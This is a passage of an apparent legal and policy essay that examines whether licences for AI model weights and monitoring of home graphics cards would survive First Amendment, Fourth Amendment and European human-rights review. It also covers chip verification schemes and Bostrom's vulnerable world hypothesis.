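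A critic quoted by Coinlive called the plan naive without military enforcement, and Buterin conceded that it was a daunting task. He also calls it a stopgap, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. The governments that wanted the pause would then have a reason to extend it to home computers. Buterin hopes that the nuisance of going online every week for signatures would make people resist such an extension. The bookkeeper, who works offline, would object. But many people already use games and programs that check a licence over the internet, and they would probably not notice the weekly signatures unless one failed to arrive.

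## Free expression and licences to share or run a model

Control C requires a licence to share or hold weights that officials judge dangerous. It regulates the file on the bookkeeper's disk, not her graphics card. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, the bookkeeper downloaded a copy, and she now runs it in private. A court could uphold a licence requirement for one of these three acts and strike it down for another.

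### What the code cases decided

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. American export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so he needed the State Department's permission to publish it. Officials refused to let him publish either the program or the paper describing it. He sued, and in 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people can read, to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs.

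The *Bernstein* ruling, often cited for the slogan "code is speech", has no legal force because the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government let Bernstein post his work before the rehearing was decided. The opinion also concerned only source code, not object code, the translation into ones and zeros that a computer runs. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) read the court as denying protection to object code. But the *Bernstein* judges expressed no view on it, as Krause (2026) points out in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, an appeals court opinion on files for printing guns.

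Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes machines do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny, the middle of the three American tiers of review, and sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption export rules were valid.

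*Universal City Studios v Corley* (2001) shows that the government can restrict a program even when its code communicates ideas. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, and film studios sued him under a 1998 copyright law. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other in source code and object code. It still upheld the order against Corley because the law applied to what the program did to a DVD, regardless of any ideas it conveyed.

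Krause's February 2026 opinion for the Third Circuit gives publishers of code less protection. New Jersey had made it a crime to send gun-printing files to residents who had no manufacturer's licence, and the company Defense Distributed challenged the law. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses something. Judges should consider whether people can read the code, who is communicating with whom, and what the code is for. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files were or how anyone used them, so the court never decided whether such files are speech.

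The ruling may not last. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further proof that it is expressive. In September, the justices told New Jersey to answer the petition (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). The Court has never ruled on whether software is speech.

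### The dispute over weights

The case against protecting model weights as speech starts from the fact that nobody can read them. Reading one of Muse Glimmer's 30 billion numbers every second would take about 950 years and teach the reader almost nothing about the model. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Rozenshtein argues that weights work as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein accepts that studying weights can teach people something, but so can taking apart a padlock, and that does not make selling padlocks a form of speech. Mark and Scher also think weights resemble object code, though they expect the First Amendment to protect the human-written programs that train and run a model.

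Weights might be defended as scientific data, which courts may protect even when the raw numbers are unreadable. Rozenshtein answers that people mainly use weights to run models, not to describe the world. That is true of the bookkeeper's compressed file, but less true of weights that a laboratory publishes with a paper so that other researchers can test its claims. Under Krause's approach, a court could protect the laboratory and still treat the bookkeeper's download as a product.

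The best argument for protection relies on what people do with the model rather than on the file. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects video games, even though buyers receive them as object code they can't read. A language model produces text, a more familiar kind of expression than a game. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, published by the conservative think tank AEI, argues that many chatbot outputs easily pass the test from the video-game case. If that is right, a government that bans the file also cuts people off from protected text.

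Supporters of this view can draw on two doctrines. The first is the right to receive information. In *Lamont v Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card requesting it. The readers had rights in America even if the foreign publishers had none. The second is editorial judgment. In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the justices said that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to display. *AI + 1A* (2026), from the think tank TechFreedom, argues that developers make similar choices when they select training data, set a model's goals and design its safeguards. Paradis (2024) also uses *Moody* to argue that laws aimed at language models raise urgent First Amendment questions.

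For open weights, the editorial argument is weaker than the argument from users' rights, which does not depend on what Meta meant to say. The *Moody* majority gave guidance to lower courts and did not finally decide the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined it, doubted whether a company expresses anything when it leaves the decisions to an AI system. Once Meta publishes its weights, others can also remove the safeguards it chose.

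*Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) rejects both arguments on the grounds that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no speech right to receive it. But the bookkeeper does have intentions, and when she asks the model to draft a letter to the tax office and then edits the draft, the letter is hers. For much the same reason, Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, expect courts to protect text that people create with a model.

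Rozenshtein concedes that a limit on sharing weights may violate users' rights if it stops them from using the model at all, just as banning a video game would. He adds that most people use models such as ChatGPT over the internet and do not need the weights. Online access does not help the bookkeeper, who runs a model at home to avoid sending her clients' records to a company. So there is probably no general right to publish weights, but a ban that left people without a private way to use a language model would raise a serious First Amendment question.

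### Downloading and private running

The strongest precedent for the bookkeeper is *Stanley v Georgia* (1969). Police searching Robert Stanley's house for evidence of illegal gambling found three reels of obscene film in his bedroom, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, although the First Amendment does not protect the sale of obscene material. It held that a state may not tell a man in his own home "what books he may read or what films he may watch".

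*Stanley* seems to count against requiring a licence to hold weights, but the decision has limits. The Court said it was not protecting possession of drugs, guns or stolen goods, and that the government might have compelling reasons to punish possession of material that could injure the country. A judge would therefore have to decide whether a dangerous model was more like a film or a gun. Georgia had mainly argued that the films might corrupt Stanley himself. In *Osborne v Ohio* (1990) the Court let states ban private possession of child sexual abuse images because the law protected the children, not the viewer's morals. A government that feared a home-made virus would likewise argue that it was protecting other people.

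Downloading falls between publishing and private use. In 1973 the Court held that the government could stop a traveller from importing obscene films even if he wanted them only for himself, so the right to keep something at home does not always include a right to obtain it. *Lamont* helps a downloader more, but it concerned political publications that the senders could lawfully print. A court would probably let the government block people from downloading a model if it could lawfully forbid publishing it. If the model was lawful, requiring each downloader to ask permission would be much like the Post Office's card requirement in *Lamont*.

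### Information thought catastrophic

In *United States v Progressive* (1979), the government asked a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that explained how a hydrogen bomb works, because it thought the information could lead to mass death. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the explanation together largely from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry, but feared that wrongly allowing it to be published might help to cause "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

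An order like Warren's is a prior restraint, which forbids expression in advance or makes it depend on permission. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971, when the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a court could block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren thought the bomb article met that test.

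Warren's order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government gave up the case. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right. Mark and Scher conclude that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival.

*Progressive* shows that at least one judge would stop a publication if he believed the stakes were high enough. The government had advantages there that it would lack with most models, because everyone agreed that hydrogen bombs work and the government could point to particular passages in the article. But a reader would still have needed a factory to build a bomb, whereas anyone with a suitable card can use a model as soon as it downloads.

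### The safeguards from the film-censorship case

Control C would involve a standing office that approves or refuses models, which is closer to film censorship than to the single order in *Progressive*. In the 1960s Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it admitted that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and required three safeguards:

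- The censor must prove that the film is one the government may forbid.
- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court, and any freeze before the court rules must be as brief as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The safeguards matter because delay can work as a ban. An official who never answers never has to defend a refusal, and an applicant may give up before a case reaches a judge. The Court gave an idea of what "prompt" means in 1971, when it read time limits into a law on seizing obscene imports. Officials had 14 days to start a court case, and the trial court had 60 days to decide it:

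14 + 60 = 74 days, or about ten and a half weeks.

The *Bernstein* judges faulted the encryption rules for setting no time limit on officials' decisions, giving no clear criteria and providing no proper route to a court.

Not every licence needs the full set of procedural safeguards. In *Thomas v Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require them all for a permit rule for large park events, because the rule did not depend on what the organisers planned to say. Such a rule still needs standards clear enough for a court to check how officials apply it. Officials who wanted the same exemption for model licences would have to persuade a court that their decisions did not depend on the content of what the models produce. That would be difficult if they tested models by asking questions and reading the answers.

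Vagle's October 2026 proposal would avoid this uncertainty by building First Amendment protections into any licence, whether or not weights are speech. The licence would have a much better chance in court if they are, and having to decide quickly and give reasons would burden the government little if they are not. Mark and Scher give lawmakers similar advice, which is notable because Scher works at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on chips. They want to require developers to get approval before releasing powerful models, and they think procedural safeguards make such a system easier to defend.

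The alternative is a decision with no procedure. In June 2026 the US government blocked a model that Anthropic had released. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had begun using the model. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objected to how it blocked this one.

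### Which level of scrutiny

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2025 suggest that a licence to publish model weights would probably face intermediate scrutiny. *TikTok v Garland* concerned a law that would cut off the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress could justify the law by the risk that China would collect data on 170 million American users, which was unrelated to what the videos said. The Court unanimously upheld the law, giving substantial weight to the government's predictions about national security.

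*Free Speech Coalition v Paxton*, the case on age checks for pornographic websites, extended the same test to a law that openly depended on content. The majority reasoned that children have no right to see such material and that the checks burdened adults only incidentally. Supporters of control C could argue that nobody has a right to get help with mass murder, so a licence burdens legitimate users only incidentally. But *Paxton* supports a quick check better than a ban, because an adult in Texas can see the website after proving her age, while a person refused a licence cannot hold the model at all.

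The test a court applies to a licence could also depend on the government's reason for requiring it. The Supreme Court explained this principle in 1968, when it upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?*, by the free-speech group FIRE, summarises the test from that case. The government's interest must be important and unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule must restrict speech no more than that interest requires. FIRE adds that the test is hard to apply to AI because the same system can talk one moment and act the next.

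If officials require a licence for a model because it can break into computer networks by itself, they are objecting to something it does, as the film studios did in *Corley*, and intermediate scrutiny seems likely. If they require one because the model explains how to make a virus, the harm depends on a person reading the answer and acting on it. A court could easily treat that licence as a restriction on information and apply strict scrutiny.

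A licence requirement could survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a test stricter than intermediate scrutiny and still let the government bar Americans from training listed terrorist groups to settle disputes peacefully. Mark and Scher draw on the case to argue that courts can accept a danger that has not yet happened, and that this argument fits biological weapons better than an AI system escaping control. But the ban in *Holder* covered work coordinated with named groups and left people free to speak independently. A developer who publishes weights for everyone is not working with a terrorist group, even if one later downloads the file.

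Some lawyers think the First Amendment objection is overstated. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called it "quite weak" as applied to a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. It would not have made ordinary people seek permission to hold a model, so its defenders did not have to answer the bookkeeper's claim.

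### The European test

European judges could rule on the bookkeeper's claim without deciding whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. In *Autronic v Switzerland* (1990), the Swiss authorities had refused to let a company use a satellite dish to show Soviet television at a trade fair. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 covers the means of receiving information, because restricting the means interferes with the right to receive it. A model that people use to get answers is arguably such a means, though a government could reply that a dish, unlike a model, only passes on what someone else has said. Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* makes the narrower claim that Article 10 protects the freedom to share research results.

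The Convention does not presume that prior restraints are unlawful, but the Strasbourg court gives them the most careful scrutiny. In 1991 it ruled on British court orders that had stopped newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a retired intelligence officer's memoir. It accepted the orders up to the book's publication in the United States in July 1987, but found that they violated Article 10 after that, because the contents were no longer secret. A European government trying to ban a widely copied model would face a similar objection. The government could answer that each new copy of a dangerous model creates another possible attacker, whereas a published secret cannot become secret again.

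In a 2012 case about Turkey's blocking of Google Sites, the European court also required a precise legal framework and effective review by judges. These requirements resemble the *Freedman* safeguards, although the court would also weigh the restriction's benefit against its harm to expression.

### What a lawful version of control C would contain

The two halves of control C have very different prospects in an American court.

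| Act | Best argument against a licence | Best argument for it | Probable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Researchers use them to communicate, and readers have a right to the output | The file is a working tool | Intermediate scrutiny; strict if the licence depends on what the model tells people |
| Downloading them | *Lamont*: people may receive information without asking officials | A ban on supply can include a ban on obtaining | Probably the same as for publishing |
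| Running them at home | *Stanley*: the state may not control private reading | The rule protects other people, as in *Osborne* | Strict scrutiny if the court sees private use as reading; rational basis if it sees only a tool |

American officials have little experience of licensing weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* noted in August 2026 that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently left open-weight models out. A legislature that wanted a licence for publishing them, and wanted it to survive, should include at least these terms:

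- The statute, not the official, defines the danger, and it does so by what a model can do in a repeatable test, never by its opinions or the subjects it discusses.
- The agency has a fixed number of days to decide. If it misses the deadline or fails to go to court, the developer may publish.
- The agency has to prove the danger to a judge, with written reasons and an appeal on a short timetable. The judge can hear secret evidence in private.
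- The licence covers weights only. Scientific papers, source code and criticism of the agency's decisions need no permission.
- The agency must consider milder measures before refusing, such as access for approved researchers, and must reopen a refusal when a similar model is already in wide circulation.

The deadline would cause the most difficulty. Testing a powerful model can take longer than censoring a film, and nobody can recall the weights after a mistaken approval. A court might therefore allow a longer freeze than the Maryland censors could have had, but the government would need to justify each extension. A developer could shorten the wait by submitting a model for testing before it was finished.

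The licence to hold weights is much harder to defend. A rule that made the bookkeeper apply before running any model would probably fail, because it would burden millions of harmless users to find a few dangerous ones. A ban on holding listed models would have a better chance if the list were public, the offence required her to know that her model was on it, and she had time to delete a copy she had downloaded lawfully. She would also need a way to challenge the listing herself, since Meta might not sue over an old model.

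## Privacy and the monitoring of private computing

To enforce a ban on holding a listed model, officials would have to find out who holds one, and a bookkeeper's computer gives no outward sign that it contains one. How much they would learn about her life depends on what they look at. Monitoring could mean reading a shop's sales list, which contains one line about her, or copying everything she has typed into the model, which includes her clients' debts and divorces.

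### What each kind of monitoring would show

The kinds of monitoring in this table run from the least revealing to the most.

| What officials look at | What they would learn about the bookkeeper | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase register | Her name, her address and the card she bought | Whether she uses it for games, tax work or anything else |
| Cloud customer checks | Who she is, how she pays, and how many hours she rents on which chips | Anything she does on her own card |
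| Chip location | Her region or, with a finer method, her building | What the chip computes |
| Electricity use | When she is at home, asleep or running a heavy job | Which program draws the power |
| Log of computations | Which models she runs, when and for how long | What she asked them |
| Prompts and replies | Her questions, her drafts and her clients' affairs | Very little about her work |

Which form of monitoring reveals more can depend on the hardware. Officials learn less from a location signal sent by a rack in a commercial data centre than from a sales record, because the building's location is already known. The same signal from a laptop would let them track its owner's travels.

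Electricity use is a poor guide to what one home card is doing. An RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, so the seven-second reply calculated earlier would use about 4,000 joules, or 1.1 watt-hours. A meter that reports every 15 minutes would record that as an extra 4.5 watts on average, less than an LED bulb uses. An hour of continuous use would add about 144 watt-hours to each reading, about what a 1.5-kilowatt kettle uses in six minutes, and someone playing a game on the same card could produce the same figures. A server with eight H100s is much easier to spot because it can draw about 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly eight times what an average American home uses.

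A log could show that the bookkeeper ran Muse Glimmer for two hours on a Sunday, but only her prompts would show whether she was working on a tax return or a poison. Officials who want to stop dangerous uses, not just find banned files, would therefore want to read prompts, the most revealing kind of monitoring.

### Why people run models at home

Someone who uses an online chatbot sends each question to a company, which usually keeps a copy. Deleting the conversation may not get rid of it. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because publishers who were suing the company over copyright wanted them as possible evidence. The order lasted until September and covered millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

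No company holds a record of what the bookkeeper asks, so a court cannot order a company to preserve one. Officials who want to know what she asked have to go to her, normally with a warrant, so she will probably find out about their inquiry.

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that people with more dangerous governments need open-weight models. He imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest with an AI model's help. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a spy or a dishonest employee can steal them, and her government can ask for them. Paid services also usually require a card from a bank they accept, which excludes many people under authoritarian rule. Gladstein says the foundation has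 equipped dozens of advocates with AI assistants in the past year. He has seen activists use such tools to make apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

Gladstein overstates some of this. He says nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face, but China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. A local model may also leave its conversations on the laptop, where police who seize it can read them. And he admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need, so a dissident without a good computer gains little for now. His main point still holds, because a government cannot get the dissident's plans from a company that never had them.

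Gladstein defends open weights, but his dissident would also have reason to fear control D, the monitor or kill switch in every consumer graphics card. Manufacturers sell much the same cards around the world, so a monitor that Congress required could end up in a card in Bangkok. The UN human rights office gave a similar warning about encryption in 2022, saying that back doors required by one country were likely to spread to software used in others.

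### Searches of the home in American law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A judge reviewing a monitoring rule would ask whether the monitoring was a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable.

In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under hot lamps, so they pointed a heat-sensing camera at his Oregon home from a car across the street. The camera showed only that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. In *Kyllo v United States* (2001) the Supreme Court held that this was a search, although the agents had stayed outside and the camera had shown no people. It rejected the government's argument that the camera had detected nothing intimate, because in the home "all details are intimate details". Under the Court's rule, officials conduct a search when they use a device that is not in general public use to learn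 something about a home that they could otherwise learn only by going in.

A log of what the bookkeeper's card computes would reveal much more than the heat of a wall. The government might reply that the monitor was already inside the card when she bought it. The Court considered a similar case in *United States v Karo* (1984), where drug agents had a radio beeper hidden in a can of ether before the buyers collected it. It held that handing over the can was not a search, but that monitoring the beeper inside a private house was.

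The law has given less protection to records that someone else holds. Under the third-party doctrine, which the US Supreme Court developed in 1970s cases on bank records and dialled telephone numbers, people generally cannot expect information they hand to a company to stay private from the government. *Carpenter v United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. The FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, and the Court held that this was a search even though phone companies kept the records.

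The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the rule to two hours of location data. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had a warrant requiring Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the robbery. The Court compared the data with emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was good enough.

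Chatbot prompts look a lot like those documents, so police would probably need a warrant for them too. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a legal explainer, says the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information but leaves open what happens to records such as search terms. Lists of graphics card buyers and cloud companies' bills are more like the bank records in the older cases, so they would probably get less protection.

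*Chatrie* also shows why it matters where a record is kept. Google received more than 11,000 of these location warrants in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the data from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The change gave users more privacy, but the police lost a method that had led them to a robbery suspect.

A search can be lawful if it is reasonable, and the Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) shows how a court might approve monitoring of every home in a city. Naperville, Illinois, gave residents electricity meters that recorded their use every 15 minutes, and nobody could opt out. The city kept the readings for up to three years:

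4 an hour × 24 hours × 365 days × 3 years = 105,120 readings per home.

A refrigerator, a television and a grow light each draw power in a different pattern, so electricity readings can suggest when people sleep, eat and go out. The judges followed *Kyllo* and held that collecting the readings was a search, but they found it reasonable because the city's utility was modernising the grid, not looking for crimes, and nobody had to enter a home. The city had also promised not to give the data to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges added that their conclusion could change if the city took readings more often or let officials outside the utility see them more easily.

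Most of those reasons would count against a monitoring device built into home graphics cards. It would be meant to find people breaking the law, would report to enforcers, and would record more than a meter does.

Events in Sacramento show why Naperville's promise about the police mattered. EFF, whose lawyers represented residents there, says that police repeatedly asked the city's electric utility to search the records of all 650,000 customers for signs of cannabis growing. The utility passed on more than 33,000 tips. In November 2025 a judge held that this broke a California law on the confidentiality of electricity data, because searching everyone's records without any report of a crime is not an investigation. The Sacramento County Superior Court (2026) entered judgment in January, granting the residents' petition only in part. The judge had dismissed their claim under the state constitution,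 so their protection rests on a statute that legislators could change. Such records would be very useful to officials looking for undeclared H100s under control B, the register and monitoring of larger holdings, because a 10-kilowatt server and a room full of grow lights both stand out on a meter.

People who want to monitor computers to prevent a catastrophe can cite *Indianapolis v Edmond* (2000). The US Supreme Court struck down roadblocks at which police looked for drugs, but said that a suitably limited roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. A government with evidence of a particular plot might use that reasoning to justify monitoring some computers for a short time, but it would be much harder to justify a permanent monitor in every card.

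Inspections of companies under control B would face an easier test than monitoring at home. Regulators may inspect a few closely regulated businesses, such as gun dealers and mines, without a warrant. In 2015 the Court refused to add hotels to that group and held that hotel owners must have a chance to challenge a demand for guest records before they face a penalty. A company with nine H100s could probably claim at least the same chance to challenge a demand, and a person who kept them in her garage could probably insist on a warrant.

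### European limits on records about everyone

European courts put more emphasis on whether the state should collect or keep the information at all. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of a boy acquitted of attempted robbery and of a man whose case prosecutors had dropped. The European Court of Human Rights held that keeping them indefinitely violated the right to private life, and criticised the policy as "blanket and indiscriminate". A government that registered every buyer of a graphics card would similarly have to explain why it needed the records, how long it would keep them and who could see them.

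The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of telephone and internet records in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). It struck down a directive that made companies store data about everyone's communications and locations for six months to two years, even though the data did not include what people said. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the court allowed an exception for governments facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". They may order general storage for a limited time if a court or independent body can review the order. A government that feared AI-assisted attacks would rely on the word "foreseeable", but the exception covers data about communications, not their content, so it would be a weak basis for reading prompts.

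The closest European precedent for control D is the European Court of Human Rights' *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russian law required messaging services to store the content of all messages for six months and to give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt them. In July 2017 the FSB, Russia's security service, demanded Telegram's help in decrypting messages from six phone numbers whose users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that those users had switched on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, and that it could not comply without weakening encryption for all its users.

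Telegram user Anton Podchasov and 34 other people challenged the order, but Russian courts held that it did not affect their rights. The European court disagreed, holding that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate because it would affect people who posed no threat and create a weakness that criminals could exploit. It added that letting officials see the content of everyone's communications without sufficient safeguards impaired the "very essence" of the right to private life.

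A monitor in every graphics card would have the same fault, since manufacturers would have to put it in ordinary users' machines to have it in a terrorist's. But Russia's case was weak. It offered nothing to refute Telegram's technical claim, and its security services could access stored messages directly without showing anyone a judge's authorisation. A democracy in which judges approved each request would have a better case if it could show that the monitor stayed inactive on everyone else's card. The court's objections to storing records extend beyond Russia. Two days after the Russian ruling, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, it found a violation in a Slovenian case about retained communications data.

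### Checks designed to reveal little

Some engineers think a regulator can learn what it needs without seeing much else. Under control A, the location check on exported data-centre chips, the regulator mainly needs to know whether a chip is in a permitted country. It can check this with a timed signal that doesn't reveal what the chip computes. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the chip can also prove its identity when it replies, and researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

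The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are, and that the method protects privacy without enabling government surveillance, but it gives little detail. Even if the signal is private, the Commerce Secretary could still keep a record of the chips and their users.

It is harder to check what chips are computing without exposing it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs, such as a limit on total computation. It has three parts:

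1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The company keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors receive fingerprints of the snapshots and the matching records, and the two sides then check together, without exposing the contents, that the recorded training would have produced those weights.
3. Governments track the supply of chips so that a company cannot hide some from inspectors.

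Inspectors would need to check only a random sample. Suppose a forbidden run used 10 per cent of a company's chips and left a trace on each. The chance that 44 randomly chosen chips would all miss it is

0.9^44 ≈ 1 per cent.

Home graphics cards do not work together on one enormous computation, so inspectors who found one that had run a forbidden model would learn nothing about the others. If one card in a million had run such a model, inspectors would need to check about 4.6 million cards to have a 99 per cent chance of finding one.

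A fingerprint also protects a company better than it would protect the bookkeeper. The weights of a new model are secret, so an outsider cannot identify the model from their fingerprint. Anyone can download Muse Glimmer and compute its fingerprint, so a log containing that fingerprint would show exactly which model she had used. If she fine-tuned her copy, its fingerprint would match no known model, and she would have to keep training records and explain them to an inspector, which a company can hire someone to do.

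Shavit excludes consumer graphics cards from his scheme and accepts that people could run illegally trained models on them without detection. He writes that policing this through hardware would mean surveillance of personal computers, which would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The scheme would also miss the hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips that companies had sold by 2023, many of which lacked the necessary security features.

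Engineers have demonstrated much less of this scheme than of the location check. Later in 2023, Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud tested ways to check training records on small language models, and their checks caught many kinds of faked records. Nobody appears to have tried the whole scheme, with logging chips and visiting inspectors, on a large commercial model. Cryptographic methods that could prove what a computer did without revealing its data were too slow for training at that scale when Shavit wrote.

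### Whether monitoring changes what people read and ask

Critics argue that monitoring has a chilling effect, meaning that people who think they are being watched avoid lawful reading and conversation. Even a well-designed check protects people's freedom to ask questions only if they trust it, and few owners could inspect a chip's software themselves.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, looked for this effect in the use of Wikipedia. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, about American surveillance of the internet. Penney's 2016 study followed 48 articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from the start of 2012 to August 2014. Monthly views had risen to about 3.0 million just before the disclosures and fell to about 2.2 million within two months:

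(3.0 − 2.2) ÷ 3.0 ≈ 27 per cent.

Views later settled below their earlier peak. Penney found no similar drop in groups of less sensitive articles, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic does not explain the result. But the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably sent unusual numbers of people to pages about terrorism, and some of the drop may have been a return to normal.

Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance. In a survey that year by PEN, a writers' organisation, about one in six of the more than 500 American writers who replied said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Worried writers may have been more likely to reply, so the share among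 all writers could be lower.

None of these studies concerned AI models. The effect could be stronger with AI models, since people's questions to chatbots reveal more about their health, marriages and money than a visit to an encyclopedia page would. People who go to the trouble of running a model at home may also be unusually sensitive to monitoring.

An American owner would find it difficult to sue over a chilling effect alone. In *Laird v Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said that Army monitoring of political activity discouraged them from speaking, because they had not shown a specific harm. A monitor inside the bookkeeper's own card might count as such a harm. The European Court of Human Rights required less of Podchasov. It accepted that the storage of his messages and the authorities' possible access to them interfered with his rights, without requiring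 proof that anyone had read them.

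## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for preventive surveillance

The courts in these cases weighed monitoring against the harms of drug dealing, robbery and terrorism. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, asked what governments would have to do if an invention let almost anyone kill millions of people. His paper makes the most developed argument for watching individuals to prevent a catastrophe. The system he describes would monitor far more than control D, which would put a monitor in every graphics card.

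### The urn and the easy bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black ball through luck rather than particular care.

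Bostrom's main example starts from the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In that world, Szilard could not persuade other physicists to stay quiet without telling them the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After losing a few cities, it would probably try to confiscate glass and batteries, using informants and police raids on homes. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

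Nuclear bombs are scarce because their materials are scarce. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity. Nielsen, a physicist, also recalls that the American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium. Governments have therefore been able to concentrate on guarding a few materials and the plants that make them, instead of watching everyone who owns metal and glass.

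### The hypothesis and the four types of vulnerability

The hypothesis says that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which he thinks describes the world today, has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing something illegal before they do it, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
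- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

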